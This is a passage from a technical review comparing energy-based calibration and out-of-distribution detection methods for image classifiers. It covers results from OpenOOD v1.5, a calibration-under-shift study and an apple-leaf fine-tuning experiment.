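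2. Compute the energies of those images and of a small set of outliers. Fit a normal density $P_1$ to the energies of the correctly classified images, and another, $P_2$, to the energies of the misclassified images and the outliers.
3. Divide the logits of each new input by

$$T(x)=T_0-\theta_1P_1(E(x))+\theta_2P_2(E(x))$$

The weights $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ minimise the squared error between the class probabilities and the labels. An energy typical of correct predictions lowers the temperature and sharpens the prediction, and an energy typical of mistakes and outliers does the opposite.

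Suppose correct predictions have energies centred at −12 and mistakes and outliers have energies centred at −7, both with a standard deviation of 2. With $T_0=1.5$, $\theta_1=2$ and $\theta_2=5$, the temperatures are:

| Energy | Temperature |
|---|---|
| −25 | 1.50 |
| −12 | 1.14 |
| −7 | 2.48 |
| −3 | 1.63 |

The temperature rises with energy only up to a point. An input with an energy of −3 looks less familiar than a typical outlier, but the method softens its prediction less. At very low energies, both densities vanish and only $T_0$ remains. The method is therefore no better than ordinary temperature scaling at preventing overconfidence far from the data, where a ReLU network's energy can fall without limit.

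Kim and Kwon tested ten networks on normal and corrupted images, and energy-based calibration had the lowest average ECE on all ten. For a DenseNet201 trained on CIFAR-10, the ECE was 12.9% without correction, 9.3% with temperature scaling, 5.8% with the next-best method and 4.5% with energy-based calibration. The advantage was smaller on ImageNet, where the ECE was 4.9%, compared with 5.5% for temperature scaling. The method hardly improved detection. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data and textures as the unfamiliar data, its AUROC was 0.750, compared with 0.748 for temperature scaling.

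The new method had an advantage in these comparisons because only it used outliers. Kim and Kwon gave it between 100 and 3,500, depending on the dataset. The improvement could come from the outliers, with the energy contributing little.

### Calibration when every method sees outliers

Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, separated the two explanations. They added outliers, labeled with equal probability for every class, to the data used to fit the simpler calibration methods. They also ran energy-based calibration without outliers.

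Their eight datasets had realistic shifts instead of artificial corruptions. Four were medical:

- mammograms from different scanners;
- chest X-rays from a second database;
- retinal photographs taken in other countries with other equipment;
- tissue slides from hospitals with different staining.

The others covered new subtypes of known classes (two datasets), wildlife cameras in new places, and drawings or paintings of objects that the network had learned from photographs. The researchers trained 420 networks with five training losses. Some networks used one of six architectures and started from random weights, and the rest started from large pretrained models, up to five per dataset. The outliers were always photographs of textures, and there were about a tenth as many of them as familiar calibration images.

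For single networks, calibration methods that used the textures did best under shift on every dataset, even the medical ones, whose images look nothing like textures. This held for both ECE and the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the labels. Temperature scaling with textures did at least as well as energy-based calibration, and Roschewitz and colleagues found no significant differences between the methods when all of them used outliers. The energy term therefore seems to have contributed little to Kim and Kwon's results.

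Temperature scaling uses one temperature for every input, so it cannot adjust for how unfamiliar an input is. The uniform labels on the textures probably just raise that temperature, which makes the classifier less confident about everything. Suppose a classifier is right 90% of the time on familiar data and 75% of the time under shift, with an average confidence of 0.90 on both. Lowering the average confidence to 0.80 on both changes the gap between confidence and accuracy from 0 to 0.10 on familiar data and from 0.15 to 0.05 under shift. Calibration gets worse on familiar data and improves under shift, a trade-off that Roschewitz and colleagues found on several datasets. Better calibration under shift is therefore weak evidence that a classifier recognises unfamiliar inputs.

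The same explanation fits the ensemble results. When Roschewitz and colleagues averaged the predictions of three networks, using textures often made calibration worse under shift, and worse still on familiar data. Averaging already softens predictions, so a higher temperature may soften them too much. They recommend applying ordinary temperature scaling, without outliers, to each network before averaging.

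Density-aware calibration also did less well in the independent comparison than in Tomani and colleagues' own tests, where it had almost always improved calibration. It helped substantially on mammograms, made some methods worse on tissue slides, and changed little on three other datasets. Kim and Kwon also got mixed results when they added it to their method. It lowered the ECE on corrupted CIFAR-100 images from 11.9% to 9.0%, but raised it on corrupted CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images.

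The best training loss combined label smoothing, which moves 5% of each label's probability to a uniform distribution over the classes, with entropy regularisation, which rewards uncertain predictions on the training images. Without any later correction, networks trained from scratch with both terms had the lowest ECE under shift on seven of the eight datasets. On two of them, the ECE was half that of networks trained with cross-entropy alone. Neither term uses outliers or an estimate of density. After temperature scaling or another correction, no training loss was consistently better than plain cross-entropy.

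These are strong baselines for an energy-based training term, but Roschewitz and colleagues did not test one. Published measurements of ECE before and after energy fine-tuning are hard to find. Liu and colleagues reported none, and the detection comparisons below don't measure calibration. Hendrycks and colleagues reported calibration gains for outlier exposure, but those can't substitute for the missing measurements, because outlier exposure trains for uniform class probabilities on outliers and the energy margin loss does not.

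### Detection under a common protocol

*OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) uses the shared OpenOOD benchmark to compare about 40 detection methods on the same data and, where possible, the same networks. It divides unfamiliar images into near-OOD sets, which are hard to distinguish from the familiar data, and far-OOD sets, which are easier. When CIFAR-10 is the familiar data, the near sets are CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, and the far sets are handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenes.

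The table gives near and far AUROC, then classification accuracy on familiar images. All networks are ResNet-18s, and the figures are averages over three training runs.

| Method | CIFAR-10: near, far | Accuracy | CIFAR-100: near, far | Accuracy | ImageNet-200: near, far | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, softmax confidence | 0.880, 0.907 | 95.1% | 0.803, 0.778 | 77.3% | 0.833, 0.901 | 86.4% |
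| Ordinary training, energy | 0.876, 0.912 | 95.1% | 0.809, 0.798 | 77.3% | 0.825, 0.909 | 86.4% |
| Ordinary training, nearest neighbours | 0.906, 0.930 | 95.1% | 0.802, 0.824 | 77.3% | 0.816, 0.932 | 86.4% |
| VOS | 0.877, 0.908 | 94.3% | 0.809, 0.813 | 77.2% | 0.825, 0.910 | 86.2% |
| LogitNorm | 0.923, 0.967 | 94.3% | 0.785, 0.815 | 76.3% | 0.827, 0.930 | 86.0% |
| Rotation prediction | 0.927, 0.966 | 95.4% | 0.764, 0.884 | 76.0% | 0.816, 0.926 | 86.4% |
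| Outlier exposure | 0.948, 0.960 | 94.6% | 0.883, 0.814 | 76.8% | 0.848, 0.890 | 85.8% |

The nearest-neighbour score measures how far an image's features lie from the closest training features, so it is a rough density estimate. LogitNorm rescales the logit vector to a fixed norm during training. Rotation prediction also trains the network to predict how far an image has been rotated. Of the methods in the table, only outlier exposure trains on collected outliers.

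Outlier exposure had the best near-OOD result of any method on all three datasets, and it lowered accuracy by only about half a percentage point. Its far-OOD result was never the best, and on ImageNet-200 it was slightly worse than that of an ordinary classifier's softmax confidence. The other three methods trained on collected outliers (MCD, UDG and MixOE) did worse than outlier exposure in every near-OOD comparison. UDG's accuracy on ImageNet-200 was only 68.1%.

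The energy score itself looks less impressive in OpenOOD than in Liu and colleagues' paper, where it cut the average FPR95 on CIFAR-10 by about a third. Its AUROC in OpenOOD was slightly below that of softmax confidence on near-OOD images and slightly above it on far-OOD images, and neither difference exceeded the variation between training runs. Energy had a clearer advantage on far-OOD images for the full ImageNet dataset, with an AUROC of 0.895 against 0.852 for softmax confidence.

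Part of the disagreement probably comes from the test images. Liu and colleagues averaged results over six test sets. One contains resized scenes, which OpenOOD excludes because resizing left visible artefacts that make the images easy to detect. None of the six is a near-OOD set like those in OpenOOD. The two studies also emphasise different measures, and FPR95 can change a lot when AUROC barely moves.

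The results for VOS are more relevant to energy-based training, because VOS trains a classifier to separate artificial feature vectors from familiar ones by energy. In five of the six comparisons, its AUROC was within 0.004 of the plain energy score's. In the sixth, on far-OOD images for CIFAR-100, it was 0.015 higher. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was about 0.8 percentage points lower. Du and colleagues had reported a clear improvement over plain energy on CIFAR-10, but Isaac-Medina and colleagues also found almost none when they ran VOS themselves.

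OpenOOD can't show whether the energy margin loss does better, because nobody has added it. OpenOOD's *A standardized benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) is the project's public leaderboard, with separate rankings for four familiar datasets and for two versions that add altered images. GitPedia's *OpenOOD*, a copy of the project's documentation from June 2026, lists four methods that train on collected outliers, the same four as in the 2024 paper: outlier exposure, MCD, UDG and MixOE. It lists energy only as a score for an already trained classifier.

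#### Larger datasets

On the full ImageNet dataset, scores computed after ordinary training did better than the special training methods tested. The best score, ASH, removes most of the activations in a late layer before scoring. It had an AUROC of 0.782 on near-OOD images and 0.957 on far-OOD images, with no change in accuracy. Combining ASH with AugMix, a data augmentation method that blends several altered copies of each training image, raised these figures to 0.822 and 0.961, and AugMix raised accuracy from 76.2% to 77.6%. Although AugMix adds no training term for unfamiliar inputs, it also raised the near-OOD AUROC of softmax confidence from 0.760 to 0.775.

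Zhang, Yang and colleagues did not test training with outliers on the full dataset. They explain that outliers whose classes don't overlap with the test sets are hard to find, and that no method of this kind had succeeded at that scale.

*Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* reaches a similar conclusion about scale. Outlier exposure was nearly perfect on the usual small benchmarks but did poorly on larger ones, where energy and the largest logit worked better. The paper attributes the success on small benchmarks to the training outliers being close to the test outliers in feature space. Collecting outliers that cover what the classifier might meet is much harder for a large and varied dataset.

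### Energy fine-tuning on apple leaves

*Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (May 2026) compares the energy margin loss with six alternatives on 15,675 photographs of apple leaves. The classifier, a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet, had to recognise healthy leaves and four diseases. The training outliers were 1,600 images from ImageNet-O, a collection of images chosen because ImageNet classifiers make confident mistakes on them. The unfamiliar test images showed cars, textures and flowers.

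The plant study set $m_{\mathrm{in}}$ to the median energy of familiar validation images under the ordinary classifier, and $m_{\mathrm{out}}$ to the median energy of validation outliers, instead of using Liu and colleagues' thresholds. About half of each group therefore already satisfied its threshold when fine-tuning began, and the loss did not have to push familiar images to energies far outside the network's usual range.

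The table gives accuracy averaged over the five classes and AUROC on each unfamiliar set:

| Method | Accuracy | Cars | Textures | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, softmax confidence | 93.4% | 0.482 | 0.775 | 0.415 |
| Ordinary training, energy | 93.4% | 0.516 | 0.777 | 0.404 |
| Separate yes-or-no output for each class | 94.2% | 0.751 | 0.844 | 0.794 |
| Outlier exposure | 93.6% | 0.873 | 0.933 | 0.826 |
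| Energy margin loss, energy | 92.3% | 0.938 | 0.942 | 0.952 |
| WOODS | 91.6% | 0.777 | 0.874 | 0.762 |
| Extra class for outliers | 94.4% | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.999 |

Energy fine-tuning beat outlier exposure on all three sets, as in Liu and colleagues' experiments, but lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. On flowers its FPR95 was 21%, against 85% for outlier exposure. The plain energy score gave almost no benefit over softmax confidence. It did slightly worse on flowers and gained only 0.002 on textures, although the study describes it as a meaningful improvement. Replacing the softmax with separate yes-or-no outputs helped far more, without any outliers.

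The study gives two AUROCs for the softmax confidence baseline on flowers, 0.415 in one place and 0.58 in another, so the correct figure is uncertain. The two add up to almost exactly 1, as they would if one calculation had reversed the score's sign. Energy fine-tuning has a much higher AUROC than either figure.

The proposed explanation for the improvement involves the features as well as the score. Before fine-tuning, a detector based on distances to the nearest training features already had an AUROC of 0.81 on flowers, so the ordinary network's features contained information that its softmax output did not reflect. Fine-tuning raised this detector's AUROC to 0.98. The energy loss had moved the features of flowers and leaves farther apart, even though the training outliers came from a general image collection.

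In one example, the prediction also seems to have become less certain. The ordinary classifier was almost certain that a flower belonged to a leaf class. After energy fine-tuning, all the logits for that flower were small and its energy was −1.4, compared with −9.4 for a leaf. Five logits of zero would give an energy of −1.61, so the prediction was probably fairly uncertain. This is expected from the gradient argument, but the evidence is a single image.

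The energy margin loss is the best method here only if the extra-class network is excluded, since that network detected nearly all the outliers and had the highest accuracy. The study treats the extra-class method as an upper bound because it requires labelled outliers from the start, but outlier exposure and the energy margin loss used the same 1,600 labelled outliers. One practical disadvantage of the extra-class network is that it had to be trained again from the ImageNet weights, whereas the other two methods could fine-tune the finished leaf classifier.

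The test sets may also have been too easy to show differences between the best methods. Apple leaves look similar, so a network can learn to treat anything else as unfamiliar. A harder and more useful test would be an apple leaf with a disease missing from the training data. The study does not report how much results varied across repeated runs. It reports the best configuration found for each method but does not state which data were used to choose it.

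Training was difficult even at this small scale. With a high learning rate, outlier exposure produced uniform predictions on familiar leaves. It also did not train stably from scratch, although Hendrycks and colleagues had recommended training it that way. WOODS was the hardest to train. One of its penalty weights grew past 20, which cut validation accuracy by 20%, and training became stable only after several changes, including capping the weights at 5.

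### How the test design affects the ranking

In the first version of OpenOOD, the training and test outliers shared some classes. Zhang, Yang and colleagues write that this "silently turned OOD detection into a trivial supervised classification problem". Version 1.5 removes the shared classes, but training and test outliers can still come from the same source. For the CIFAR datasets, the training outliers are ImageNet photographs, and so are the images in Tiny-ImageNet, one of the two near-OOD test sets.

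That similarity could account for most of outlier exposure's large gain on CIFAR-100, where the near-OOD AUROC, averaged over CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, rose from 0.803 to 0.883. Hendrycks and colleagues had found that outlier exposure barely helped separate CIFAR-100 from CIFAR-10. If the AUROC for CIFAR-10 stayed near 0.80 in OpenOOD as well, the AUROC for Tiny-ImageNet must have been about 0.97. Zhang, Yang and colleagues also attribute the gain to this similarity, and note that the training outliers did little to help detect far-OOD images, which look quite different from them.

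Some earlier papers tuned their detectors on the same outliers they used for testing. OpenOOD tunes on separate validation outliers, whose classes don't appear in the test sets. However, for the CIFAR datasets, these validation images come from Tiny-ImageNet, which also supplies one of the test sets, so a tuned method may still benefit from having seen that style of image. A user who doesn't know what kind of outlier to expect wouldn't have this advantage.

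The usual near- and far-OOD scores also don't measure how well detectors handle altered images of known classes, because the familiar test images come from the same distribution as the training images. OpenOOD's full-spectrum test adds corrupted, restyled and newly collected images of the known classes and counts them as familiar. On ImageNet, this lowered the near-OOD AUROC of softmax confidence from 0.760 to 0.608, and most other methods lost more than 0.10, which shows that the detectors were partly responding to changes in appearance. Zhang, Feng and colleagues found in *The Best of Both Worlds* that outlier exposure and the energy margin loss can add to this problem by lowering accuracy on altered images.

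The labels "near" and "far" can be misleading when they are based on human judgement. In the plant study, cars were about as hard to detect as flowers for most methods, although flowers look much more like leaves to people.

Rankings also change with the network. ASH led on a ResNet-50 but did much worse on transformers. Gursoy and Mansard (2026), in *TriScore*, tested scores on four networks using images altered to fool the classifier. Several otherwise strong scores fell to nearly random performance on at least one network, and which scores failed depended on the network. Their method combines energy with how close the prediction is to changing and how stable it is when the image is flipped or cropped. It had the best average AUROC on the altered images on all four networks.

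Gursoy and Mansard describe outlier exposure and energy-based training as highly effective where retraining is possible, but they compare only scores that leave the classifier unchanged. OpenOOD compares such scores with outlier exposure but omits the energy margin loss. The plant study includes the scores and both training methods but tests them on one narrow dataset. To fill the largest gap in this evidence, a broad comparison would need to train classifiers with the energy margin loss and with outlier exposure on the same outliers, score them in the same ways, and measure calibration as well as detection.
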